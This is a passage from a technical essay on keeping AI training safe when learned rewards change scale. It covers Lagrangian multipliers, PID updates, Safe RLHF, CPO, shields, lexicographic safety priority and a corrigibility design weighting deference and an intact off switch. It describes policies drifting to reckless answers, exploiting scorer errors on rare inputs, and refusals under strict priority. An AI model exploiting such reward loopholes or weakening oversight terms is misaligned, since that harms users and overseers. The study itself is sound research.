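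A falling k causes the opposite error, and it lasts longer. Harm can't go below zero, so λ can fall by at most α · d, or 0.01 per update. If a refit halves k from 2 to 1, λ needs at least 200 updates to come down, and the system is too cautious until it does. With a strict limit, the rule can therefore raise λ much faster than it can lower it, which most developers would prefer to the reverse.

How much the overshoot matters depends on where training happens. A robot that learns in a real building does the excess harm as it learns. A chatbot's training answers go to a scorer, not to users, so the overshoot does damage only if training stops too early. In the table, a model released after 60 updates would give the reckless answer 20% of the time, even though the limit was 10% throughout.

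### Caps on the multiplier

If no policy can meet the limit, the update rule keeps raising λ, and the reward eventually has almost no influence on training. Even a temporary spike in λ can do damage, because it makes each policy update large. Developers therefore often cap λ. PKU-Alignment, which developed Safe RLHF, published a training script that caps λ at 5 and turns off reward normalisation.

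Once λ reaches its cap, it is just a fixed weight. With a cap of 5, the sedative policy without a drift charge fails when k passes 2.5. With the drift charge it can hold the 10% limit only up to k = 1.4, and at k = 3 it gives the reckless answer 73% of the time. (The script's reward and harm scores have their own scales, so these thresholds don't carry over to it.)

How a developer chooses the cap therefore matters. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sweeps fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the cap at the largest value up to which the agent still earns more than 75% of its unpenalised reward. This rule protects performance but doesn't guarantee that the cap is high enough to enforce the limit. In the paper's training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at between 0.25 and 0.46 of the cap. Because the required multiplier grows with the reward,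 rewards could have grown roughly two- to fourfold before the cap started to bind.

Unlike a frozen weight β, a capped multiplier λ still gives developers a useful signal to monitor. A rising λ shows that harm has become more rewarding relative to the penalty, and a λ stuck at its cap shows that the limit is no longer being enforced.

One recent method avoids the lag but brings back a cap. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that a multiplier responds only after a violation and can't jump straight to the required value. They replace it with a barrier, a penalty that begins before the limit and steepens as harm approaches it. The steepness depends on current harm, not a running total, so it changes as soon as the policy does. To keep the barrier from becoming infinitely steep, they cap its slope at τ by continuing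 it as a straight line near and beyond the limit.

That slope is the largest marginal penalty the barrier can impose. In the sedative example with τ = 10 and no drift penalty, the best policy has p = 0.05 at k = 1, 0.075 at k = 2 and 0.09 at k = 5. Beyond k = 5, the reward for recklessness rises faster than the barrier, and p goes to 1. The barrier handles moderate changes in scale well, but someone still has to choose τ with the largest plausible k in mind.

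### Damping the oscillation

In practice the policy also takes time to respond to the multiplier, so harm tends to swing above and below the limit. Stooke and colleagues explain this using control theory, where the standard update is an integral controller, meaning that λ is a running total of past excess harm. This total keeps growing until harm falls to the limit, so λ peaks at that point. The penalty is then too strong and pushes harm well below the limit, which lowers λ until harm rises above the limit again. In their plots the multiplier trails harm by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

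They add two terms to the running total I, giving what engineers call a PID controller:

λ = max(0, K_P · (harm − d) + K_I · I + K_D · (increase in harm since the last update))

The proportional term responds to the current excess, so it disappears when the excess does. The derivative term responds while harm is rising, even if harm is still below the limit, and is zero when harm falls. The integral term is necessary because without it the penalty would vanish once harm reached the limit.

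Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and incur costs for touching hazards. In a hard task with a twelve-jointed robot, the standard update produced large oscillations at four limits, and the proportional term removed them while keeping reward high. The derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit. Raising the integral gain alone also stopped the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

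None of this removes the excess caused by a steadily growing reward. When harm is constant, the proportional term is constant and the derivative term is zero, so only the integral term can keep λ rising, and the excess is still 2g/K_I.

The right tuning for the controller also depends on the scale of the rewards. If rewards grow tenfold, the starting multiplier and all three gains must too for learning to follow the same course. Stooke and colleagues tested this on a navigation task by multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 without adjusting the controller, and the three runs differed dramatically. With rewards ten times larger, training went as if the gains were ten times smaller, and the multiplier had still not reached its full value by the end.

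They fix this by multiplying the harm term by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the harm gradient's size, both taken with respect to the policy. In the sedative example that ratio is 2k, so the required multiplier is 1 at any scale and doesn't have to adjust when k jumps. With this correction the three runs were nearly identical. Here the developers have frozen only the scorer, the limit and the rule for comparing the two terms, while the weight and its units can still change.

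More recent update rules are designed to reduce the same instability. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an observer that adjusts the update as training conditions change, to avoid the retuning that PID controllers need for each task. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recomputes the multiplier by solving a small regularised problem on a frozen batch of recent experience.

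### Automatic updates against hand-picked weights

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, asked how close automatic updates come to the best achievable result. They used eight simulated robot tasks, four about navigation and four about moving fast without exceeding a speed limit. For each task they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted reward against harm. The slope of that curve is the extra reward gained per unit of additional permitted harm. In the sedative example the slope is 2k everywhere, but in their tasks it varied with the limit, sometimes sharply, even within a single task. The best multiplier therefore depended on both the task and the limit.

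They then compared the standard update, a PID update and the best fixed multiplier at two limits per task, with ten runs of each. The whole study used 2,480 runs. Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the standard update gave the best result within the limit 7 times, PID 6 times and the fixed multiplier twice. In the remaining case, all three exceeded the limit.

Average harm exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 cases for the standard update and in 7 for each of the other two methods. PID exceeded it by the largest proportion, on a navigation task where average harm was 27.5 against a limit of 10. This is weak evidence against PID in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of its gains, with the derivative term switched off.

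The averages also hide large differences between runs. On one speed task, PID had an average cost of 16.8, below the limit of 25, but the standard deviation across runs was 28.3. A developer who trains only one model may well get one that breaks the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

All of these runs used the gradient-ratio correction from Stooke and colleagues, so the scale of the reward can't explain the remaining variation. Tuning is probably harder without the correction. *CSPO* (2026) found that, with the standard method, a high starting value for λ often made the policy too cautious, while a low one could lead to long periods of violation or to oscillation. Developers who use a multiplier don't have to choose the weight, but they still have to choose the multiplier's starting value, step size and cap, and good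 values for all three depend on the reward scale.

### What a limit on average harm permits

Even a perfect controller limits only average harm. Suppose one prompt in ten resembles the sedative question, and no other prompt has a harmful answer that would get more reward. A policy that gives the reckless answer to every sedative question has an average harm of 0.1, which meets the limit, so λ can stay at zero. The method doesn't spread harm evenly, and training will concentrate it where each unit of harm adds the most reward.

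Negative scores add a second loophole. In Safe RLHF, safe answers have negative costs, so nine answers at −1 can offset one at +9. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions two recent attempts to set stronger requirements. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence in the system's safety, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just its mean.

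A more basic difficulty is that the correct multiplier may not identify the correct policy. At λ = 2k the sedative objective becomes

k(1 + 2p) − 2k(p − 0.1) = 1.2k

Because p has dropped out, every policy scores 1.2k, from the one that is never reckless to the one that always is. The best permitted policy earns exactly 1.2k, but maximising the objective gives no reason to choose p = 0.1. Any other multiplier leads to p = 0 or p = 1, as a fixed linear penalty does.

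*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this happens in ordinary tasks. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return. The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability, which puts it in each place a third of the time.

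Suppose the agent earns 1 point per step at the base and λ₁ or λ₂ points per step at the sites. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If either is above 1, the best policy stays for good at the site with the higher weight. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. So no combination of weights makes the right behaviour the only best policy.

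Alternating updates therefore don't settle on a single policy here. In the sedative example with α = 0.1 and no drift charge, λ ends up oscillating around 2k. When λ is just below 2k, the policy turns reckless for one update and λ jumps by 0.09. The policy then stays cautious for nine updates while λ falls by 0.01 each time. Average harm over the ten updates is exactly 0.1, but a developer who stops training at any point has a policy that is either always or never reckless.

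In real training, the policy takes time to respond to the multiplier. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the standard method on their example, the multiplier λ crossed its threshold at about the 382,000th round, but the policy didn't switch until about the 390,000th because it had to relearn the other behaviour. λ kept growing during that delay, which made the swings larger.

Their remedy adds the multiplier to what the policy observes. During training, the agent sees many different values of λ and learns the best behaviour for each. In deployment, the update rule keeps adjusting λ as the agent falls behind or gets ahead on its requirements, and the agent uses the behaviour it learned for the current value. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this satisfies the limits in the long run with probability one and earns nearly the best possible reward, provided that rewards are bounded and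 some policy satisfies the limits by some margin. In a larger test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met every requirement.

This is a sensible solution for a robot on patrol, but a long-run guarantee is of little use when the harm falls on individual people. The chatbot would have to run the harm scorer permanently and give one batch of users in ten the reckless answer. The method also starts λ at zero in deployment, so at k = 1 the first 23 batches would all get the reckless answer.

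The drift charge removes the tie more simply by making the objective curved in p, so that each λ has exactly one best policy. Setting λ = 2k + 2.2η gives p = 0.1. The multiplier has to be very accurate when the drift charge is weak (small η). If λ is too low by 0.2, the policy gives the reckless answer 12% of the time at η = 1 but 45% at η = 0.1.

### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF is the best-known use of a multiplier in language-model training. Dai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with separate reward and cost models, using λ to balance the two. The model became more helpful, and the share of harmful answers fell. In Elo ratings calculated from human judges' pairwise comparisons, the final model scored 364 points above the starting model for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness.

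To test whether adjusting the multiplier mattered, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of safety, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than the adjusting multiplier did.

This is good evidence that a multiplier can beat a rough search for a weight, but weaker evidence against fixed weights in general, since the grid includes no weights between 2 and 5, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* later got better results from a fixed penalty than from a multiplier. Both comparisons kept the reward model the same while the weights varied, so neither shows what happens when the reward scale changes while a multiplier is in use.

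The three rounds come closer to that situation, because Dai and colleagues refitted the reward model each time. From the second round on, they also added a term that discourages large scores, which would tend to shrink the scale. But they chose a new starting multiplier for each round (1, then 0.5, then 1) and raised the step size from 0.01 to 0.04 after the first round. The success of the later rounds therefore reflects this retuning as well as the update rule.

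The limit on average cost also changed, from zero or less in the first round to −3 or less in the next two. Zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers even if the cost model's scale changes, but the meaning of −3 depends on the scale. If refitting the model doubles all the costs, answers that averaged −1.5 now average −3, and a policy that used to fail the limit passes it. Freezing a limit like −3 therefore fixes how much harm is allowed only if the cost model's scale is frozen too.

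Two details of the algorithm affect how it would respond to a larger reward. The first is the update rule, which changes the logarithm of λ:

new ln λ = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

This update keeps λ positive but makes it change slowly when it is small. With a step size of 0.04 and costs one point over the limit, λ takes about 45 updates to climb from 0.5 to 5, and almost 250 if it starts from 0.1. λ falls during long safe periods, so the system responds most slowly after them.

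The second detail is that Dai and colleagues divide the combined score by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, to keep the updates from becoming too large. They leave the drift charge at full strength:

(r − λc) / (1 + λ) − drift charge

As λ grows, the weight on reward shrinks towards zero, but the weight on harm never exceeds 1, so harm can outweigh the drift charge only up to a point. In the sedative example with η = 1 and an even reference model, the probability of the reckless answer could never fall below 27%. Dai and colleagues used a drift weight of 0.1, which makes this minimum negligible. But a developer who strengthened the drift charge could make a harm limit unreachable without changing the safety term.

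### Stopping training and calibrating afterwards

The oscillation is a practical problem because developers release the model they have when training ends. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the guarantees for methods like Safe RLHF apply to the average of all the policies visited during training, not the last one. They illustrate this with a simple two-player problem in which simultaneous updates circle the solution and move slightly further away with each step. Dai and colleagues compared models from different points in the same run, partly by human evaluation, before choosing one. They did this to avoid overtraining, but it would also help them avoid a model from a bad point in the cycle.

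Li and colleagues propose optimistic updates, which first take a trial step for both the policy and the multiplier, then use the result to compute the real step. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if training can set the probability of every answer directly. For a neural network, it converges near the best policy, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

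The reward scale matters even here. The suggested step sizes are inversely proportional to the largest possible score. If the scores double, the multiplier has to move about twice as far in steps about half as large.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged, so λ doesn't have to be adjusted while the model is changing. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. Because a larger λ never increases average cost under the method's theoretical policy, binary search on a small set of calibration prompts can find the right value without oscillation.

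In tests on two three-billion-parameter models, values of λ below the calibrated one (0.6 for the Llama model) let harm exceed the limit, while higher values met the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still achieved the best overall trade-off, as one might expect from a method that retrains the model. The results also depended on the judge. Scores from separate reward and cost models changed clearly with λ, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely moved, apparently because it tended to rate an answer high on both helpfulness and harmlessness or low on both.

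After calibration λ stays fixed, so LARA has the same weakness as any frozen weight. If the developers doubled the reward scale in the sedative example and kept the old λ of 4.2, the theoretical policy would again give the reckless answer 45% of the time. LARA is easier to correct, though, because one more search over the calibration prompts finds the new value. Developers have to repeat that search whenever the reward model changes, and the prompts must still resemble what users ask.

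## Hard constraints and strict priority for safety

Penalties and multipliers measure harm in units of reward, so they have to keep up when the reward grows. A hard constraint avoids the comparison by removing harmful options before anything looks at reward. Let F be the set of options that remain, chosen without reference to the learned reward r, and let a* be the best of them. Then for any positive k:

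r(a*) ≥ r(a) for every a in F

k · r(a*) ≥ k · r(a) for every a in F

So a* is still the best option after rescaling. In the sedative example, F contains only the cautious answer, so the reckless answer is excluded even though it would score 3,000 at k = 1,000. If we add the third answer from earlier, which explains how doctors taper the drug (reward 2, harm 0), it beats the cautious answer by 2k to k at every scale.

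With a drift charge, no finite penalty could reduce the reckless answer's probability to zero, but removing the answer does. The reward scale k still affects the choice between the two permitted answers, and therefore how helpful the system is, but it no longer affects this harm. If the reference model favours the two answers equally and η = 1, the policy picks the more useful one 73% of the time at k = 1 and 95% at k = 3.

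The options in the proof can also be whole policies, such as all policies with average harm of at most 0.1. The lag described in the previous section therefore comes from using a moving weight to search for the best of these policies, not from the harm limit itself.

### Masks and shields

Masking is the simplest way to remove options. The system sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy gives the reckless answer 50% of the time, the useful one 30% and the cautious one 20%, masking the reckless answer raises the other two to 60% and 40%.

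A mask requires a list of the available actions and a correct judgment of whether each one is safe before the system acts. That is easy for a robot with a dozen commands. It is harder for a language model, which picks one word or word fragment at a time, because harm usually depends on the whole answer. Developers can instead generate several complete answers and discard those that the harm scorer flags, but they need a fallback, such as a standard refusal, in case it flags all of them.

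Whether a physical action is safe often depends on what happens next. A shield checks each proposed action against a prediction and replaces it if necessary. Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026), in *PoSafeNet*, use a common version for robots. Each safety rule has a function b that is positive while the robot is safe, such as its distance from a wall, and the shield enforces

rate of change of b ≥ −κ · b

With κ = 1, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to 0.5. If the policy outputs 3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, the shield substitutes 2, the nearest permitted speed, regardless of reward. The shield needs equations for how the robot moves and how it responds to each command. If the real robot brakes more slowly than the equations predict, it can still hit the wall.

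PoSafeNet also learns κ along with the policy by imitating demonstrations. At κ = 5, the robot may approach at 10 metres per second from the same 2 metres. In theory it never reaches the wall at either value, but the larger value leaves less room for error in the equations. So even if a designer freezes a safety rule, training can still change its margin.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SafeExplorer* that nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the world responds. They aim for as few failures as possible. A separate recovery policy takes over whenever a robot leaves a safe region that the designer has defined around its normal upright pose. Across three simulated robots, this reduced falls during training by factors of 21 to 255 compared with a standard algorithm. On the robot where recovery worked worst, 8.7% of interventions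 still ended in a fall. The method also assumes a working recovery controller already exists.

### Updates confined to a feasible region

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) needs no model of the world. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, have each training update solve a small problem of its own:

maximise the estimated gain in reward

subject to estimated harm ≤ d and KL(new policy ‖ old policy) ≤ δ

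The second condition keeps each step small, because the estimates come from the old policy's behaviour and become unreliable as the new policy moves away from it.

Multiplying the reward by k multiplies every candidate's estimated gain by k, so the same candidate wins. CPO does calculate a multiplier, but from scratch at each update, so a jump in the reward scale can't leave the multiplier outdated. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with an ordinary multiplier on simulated robots. In one task, a four-legged robot learned to run at around the 350th update, and harm spiked before the ordinary multiplier adjusted. Fixed weights did badly on the same task. A weight of 1 allowed very high levels of harm, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

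The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It says that after an update

expected harm ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change in expected future harm, in any situation, from letting the new policy choose the next action. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, total discounted harm can't exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee rules out nothing. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, γ is 0 and the excess disappears, leaving only the errors from sampling and from solving the problem approximately.

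To allow for such errors, Achiam and colleagues apply the limit to the harm cost plus the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time, as predicted by a model that keeps learning. The added term is never negative, so the model's mistakes can make the limit stricter but not looser. This is a good way to attach a learned part to a frozen harm cost. In the experiments, the added term offset nearly all of CPO's approximation errors.

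CPO needs samples of harm from the current policy and a starting policy that is already within the limit. If an error takes the policy so far outside the limit that no small step can bring it back, CPO takes the step that reduces harm fastest, regardless of its effect on reward. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same kind of recovery step for limits that apply in each situation.

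### Harm first, reward among ties

Lexicographic choice works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The system compares options on harm first and uses reward only to choose among those that tie for least harm. Those tied options form the set F in the proof above, so rescaling the reward doesn't change the system's choice. Unlike a mask, this rule always leaves at least one option, but it requires harm scores precise enough to identify ties.

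Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out which preferences call for such an ordering. They start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s for preferences between lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
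- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are equivalent to maximising the average of a single number. Lexicographic choice drops one of the four, Continuity. Suppose the useful answer is better than the cautious one, and both are better than a catastrophe. Continuity requires that, at some chance of catastrophe, gambling on the useful answer is exactly as good as giving the cautious one. Shakerinava and colleagues replace this with an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the catastrophe, however small, makes an option worse than every safe option. The gamble is better than the cautious answer when the chance is zero and worse when it is any higher, so the two are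 never equally good. Continuity still holds among safe outcomes.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that the other three axioms lead to a list of numbers compared lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of events by adding Memorylessness, which says that past events don't affect preferences about the future. Their main theorem states that preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Memorylessness exactly when the utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ has the form

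u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) · u(τ)

Here u and r are lists of numbers, and Γ is a matrix that replaces the usual discount factor. Unless e is an event after which nothing matters, Γ has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it. With safety listed first and reward second, the formula becomes

total safety = safety now + (positive number) × later safety

total reward = reward now + (any number) × later safety + (positive number) × later reward

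The first line doesn't include reward, so no learned reward can change the safety comparison. Under the same structure, multiplying the reward by k, or adding any multiple of the safety number to it, leaves every preference unchanged. The second invariance protects against a learned reward that gives credit for harm, not just one that has been rescaled.

Safety First also fixes the list's length at two and puts the probability of staying safe (minus 1) first. The best policies are then simpler than in a constrained problem. Under a few technical conditions, one policy that never randomises is best from every starting point. By contrast, the best policy in the sedative problem with a harm limit of 0.1 has to randomise.

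Shakerinava and colleagues point out that strict priority suits only goals that people refuse to trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon. They offer no new training algorithm and say that lexicographic optimisation is still challenging.

### Imitating strict priority with finite weights

Most training software maximises a single number, but a weighted sum can still give safety strict priority if the terms below safety are bounded, as described earlier, and any two unequal harm scores differ by at least some amount g. If the lower terms can differ by at most R in total, any safety weight above R/g is enough. If harm scores can differ by as little as 0.0001, the weight has to exceed 10,000 times R.

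Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*, derive the smallest sufficient weight for ranked objectives when each may fall short of its best value by a set amount, called slack. The weight is the reward gained by breaking the limit divided by the size of the breach. With a slack of 0.1 in the sedative example, it is 2k/0.9, or about 2.2k. A designer who enforces strict priority through a weight must therefore account for the reward scale again.

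Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses finite weights to make a system corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or switch it off. In the simplest version an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval or shut itself down. It maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

| Weight | Score | Values |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Deference: waits for approval | 1 if it waits, −1 if not |
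| α₂ | Leaves the off switch working | −1 to 0 |
| α₃ | Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 if not |
| α₄ | Low impact: keeps future options open | −1 to 0 |
| α₅ | Usefulness at the task | −B to B |

The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy three gaps:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) · α₅

For the first gap, an assistant that doesn't wait loses 2α₁ on deference and can gain at most 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on impact and 2Bα₅ on the task. Requiring the loss to exceed the total gain, then halving both sides, gives the condition. In the third gap, |c_min| acts as the smallest impact penalty, which has to outweigh the whole range of task scores. Nayebi proves that, with exact scores, the best assistant in a single round always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible impact, and only then pursues the task.

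Suppose B = 1, |c_min| = 0.1 and α₅ = 1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet every condition. If a refit widens the range of task scores and raises B to 1.1, the third gap condition fails, and above B = 1.5 the first fails too. The design therefore depends on a bound that the learned task reward can't exceed.

The five scores would themselves be learned in practice, and a second theorem covers the resulting errors. In a single round, the probability of a failure is at most

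(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (planning error + 4 × model error)

where each Δ measures how comfortably the weights satisfy one of the gaps. For the weights above, the first bracket is about 11. Keeping the failure probability below 1% would require a combined error of at most 0.0009, on an objective that can vary by more than 150 points. Increasing the weights doesn't solve this, because each weight also multiplies the errors in its own score.

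Nayebi's abstract describes scores learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to stay within a fixed limit for every possible history. A network can be very accurate on average and badly wrong on a rare input, and training a policy against its scores tends to find such inputs. Test accuracy therefore does not establish the theorem's main assumption.

The version for longer tasks is harder still to apply. It requires every Δ to exceed 2 · B_max · γ / (1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. But Δ₃ is always smaller than α₄ and B_max is always larger than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ / (1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means γ is below 1/9. Agents for long tasks are often trained with γ near 0.99. Nayebi suggests that future versions could widen the gaps as γ approaches 1. But larger weights also raise B_max, so no choice of weights satisfies this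 condition for γ near 0.99, though a different proof might give a weaker condition.

Nayebi lists other limits. The signals for truthfulness and impact work for chats of around 4,000 tokens, but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. Developers have to calibrate the gaps by hand. The impact score doesn't yet extend to open-ended actions such as robot control or writing code, and the guarantees aren't yet linked to audits or other policy requirements. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent altered by an attacker will ever break the rules.

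### When every option carries some risk

So far the safe answers have had a harm cost of exactly zero, but real answers always carry some risk, if only because a user might misread them. Suppose the harm cost is the probability of injury. A refusal has a reward of 0 and a risk of 0.0010, since the user may then guess at a schedule. The useful answer about tapering has a reward of 2 and a risk of 0.0011.

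A harm limit of zero forbids both the refusal and the useful answer. Strict priority picks the refusal, even if the useful answer is a million times more valuable. This protects the system from an inflated reward but also prevents it from responding to a real benefit. The result is worse with a learned harm scorer, because two estimates will almost never tie. Reward would hardly ever matter, and noise in the fourth decimal place could determine which answer the user gets.

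Moral philosophers face the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three positions. The first forbids any action that might break the rule, which rules out almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which might kill a pedestrian. The second forbids only actions that are certain to break the rule, so it would hardly ever apply because almost nothing is certain. The third sets a threshold between these extremes, much as engineers do with a harm limit d.

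A designer can set a tolerance as a fixed limit, such as a risk of 0.01, or as slack measured from the safest available option. Neither depends on the learned reward, so rescaling the reward doesn't change the choice, and slack always leaves at least one option. But applying slack to one pair of options at a time can create a cycle. Take three answers with risks of 0, 0.008 and 0.016, rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and a slack of 0.01. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, because each pair counts as tied on risk and the higher reward wins. Yet the first beats the third, because the gap between their risks exceeds the slack. Measuring every option from the safest one avoids this cycle and picks the second answer, although removing the safest answer from the list changes the choice to the third, which is the riskiest.

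### The threshold problem

Smith and Jackson (2006) raised a deeper objection to thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of their example, two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing someone who threatens people unknowingly. You can't tell whether these skiers are deliberate attackers or unknowing threats.

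Suppose the theory permits shooting a skier if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%, and each of two skiers independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. The theory then permits each shot considered alone. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so the theory prohibits shooting both.

AI developers have to make the same choice about what to count. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers that each carry an independent risk of 0.001, the chance of at least one harm is 63%. An agent's plan might exceed the limit as a whole even if every step is under it.

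One reply is to judge each act separately, but then the verdict depends on the number of bullets, which seems irrelevant. If a marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet, that single act would be forbidden, although two separate shots would be allowed.

Another approach is to count the total risk of a whole sequence of actions. Huemer objects that this would shut down the courts. Suppose the threshold for punishing an innocent person is 10%, and a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or 0.01%. After 1,054 such convictions, the chance of at least one mistake passes 10%. The evidence needed to convict the next defendant would also depend on how many people the court had already convicted.

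David Enoch and two colleagues proposed in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person who might be wronged. Shooting both skiers is then permissible, because neither faces more than an 8% risk of wrongful death. Huemer replies that the same person can face several risks that add up, and that the rule has terrible results when chance selects the victims. A 10% threshold would forbid shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, but would allow a missile strike on one of ten cities picked at random, which is certain to kill a million people, because each resident's risk is only 10%.

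Huemer prefers to abandon absolute priority and give the prohibition a large but finite weight, so that a 1% chance of breaking it counts one hundredth as much as breaking it for certain. The encyclopedia describes a compromise that keeps some of the absolutist's verdicts. If saving lives can never add more than 100 points and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000, then no number of lives justifies a killing that is certain to happen, but enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10%. This is the bounded weighted sum again, so its protection depends on the bound.

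I don't expect any of these replies to determine what limit the developer of an AI system should set. A fixed limit is still unaffected by rescaling, but the developer has to decide whether it applies to an answer, a user, a task or the whole deployment.

### Infeasible constraints and weak training signals

Several hard rules can leave a system with no permitted action. One rule might forbid a chatbot from advising on changes to a prescription, while another forbids it from leaving a user in dangerous withdrawal without instructions, and a single question can trigger both. Wong and colleagues handle such conflicts by correcting the robot's action for one rule at a time, applying the higher-priority rules last so that they prevail. If the designer leaves a pair of rules unranked, the formal guarantee requires that correcting for one doesn't break the other. Their navigation and robot-arm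 tasks meet this condition by design, but their driving task may not, so the evidence for safety in that task comes from tests.

Hard constraints can also leave the policy with little to learn from. Suppose engineers mask the reckless answer throughout training, leaving only the cautious one. The system gives the cautious answer every time, whatever probabilities the underlying network assigns, so training provides no signal to change the network. If the network started out assigning both answers equal probability and someone later removes the mask, the system will give the reckless answer half the time. Training with the original penalty of 4 and a drift charge instead of the mask would have reduced that to 12%.

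Shields distort the training signal in a different way. If training credits the policy with the result of a replacement action, proposing an unsafe action earns as much reward as proposing the replacement. Daneshmand and colleagues show that standard updates are biased whenever a recovery policy produces part of the data. Their correction adjusts the learned policy only for the steps it chose, but still counts rewards earned during a recovery towards the total. They also train the learned policy to copy recovery actions, but only from successful recoveries.

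Even so, they expect the recovery policy to stay active after deployment. Developers could add a small penalty for each intervention to discourage unsafe proposals. That penalty would have less influence as the learned reward grew, but the shield would still block the unsafe actions it recognised.

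## How normalising rewards changes the weight of the safety term

Unlike a mask or a shield, a penalty acts through the training objective, and many training algorithms rescale scores before using them. The arithmetic so far assumed that training uses r − 4c as written, but developers of language models often standardise scores first by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They can do this before or after adding the terms together, and the order determines whether a growing reward scale k can still outweigh a frozen penalty.

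### Scoring each answer against its group

To know whether an answer deserves reinforcement, training has to compare its score with what the policy usually earns on the same prompt. Older methods train a second network to predict that. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, uses other answers to the same prompt instead:

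1. The policy writes a group of G answers to one prompt.
2. The reward functions score each answer.
3. Each answer receives an advantage, A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on the size of each update and usually a drift charge.

With a reward and a harm cost, there are two ways to carry out the third step. Joint standardisation adds the terms first and standardises the sum. Separate standardisation standardises each term and then adds them:

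joint: A = standardised(r − βc)

separate: A = standardised(r) − β · standardised(c)

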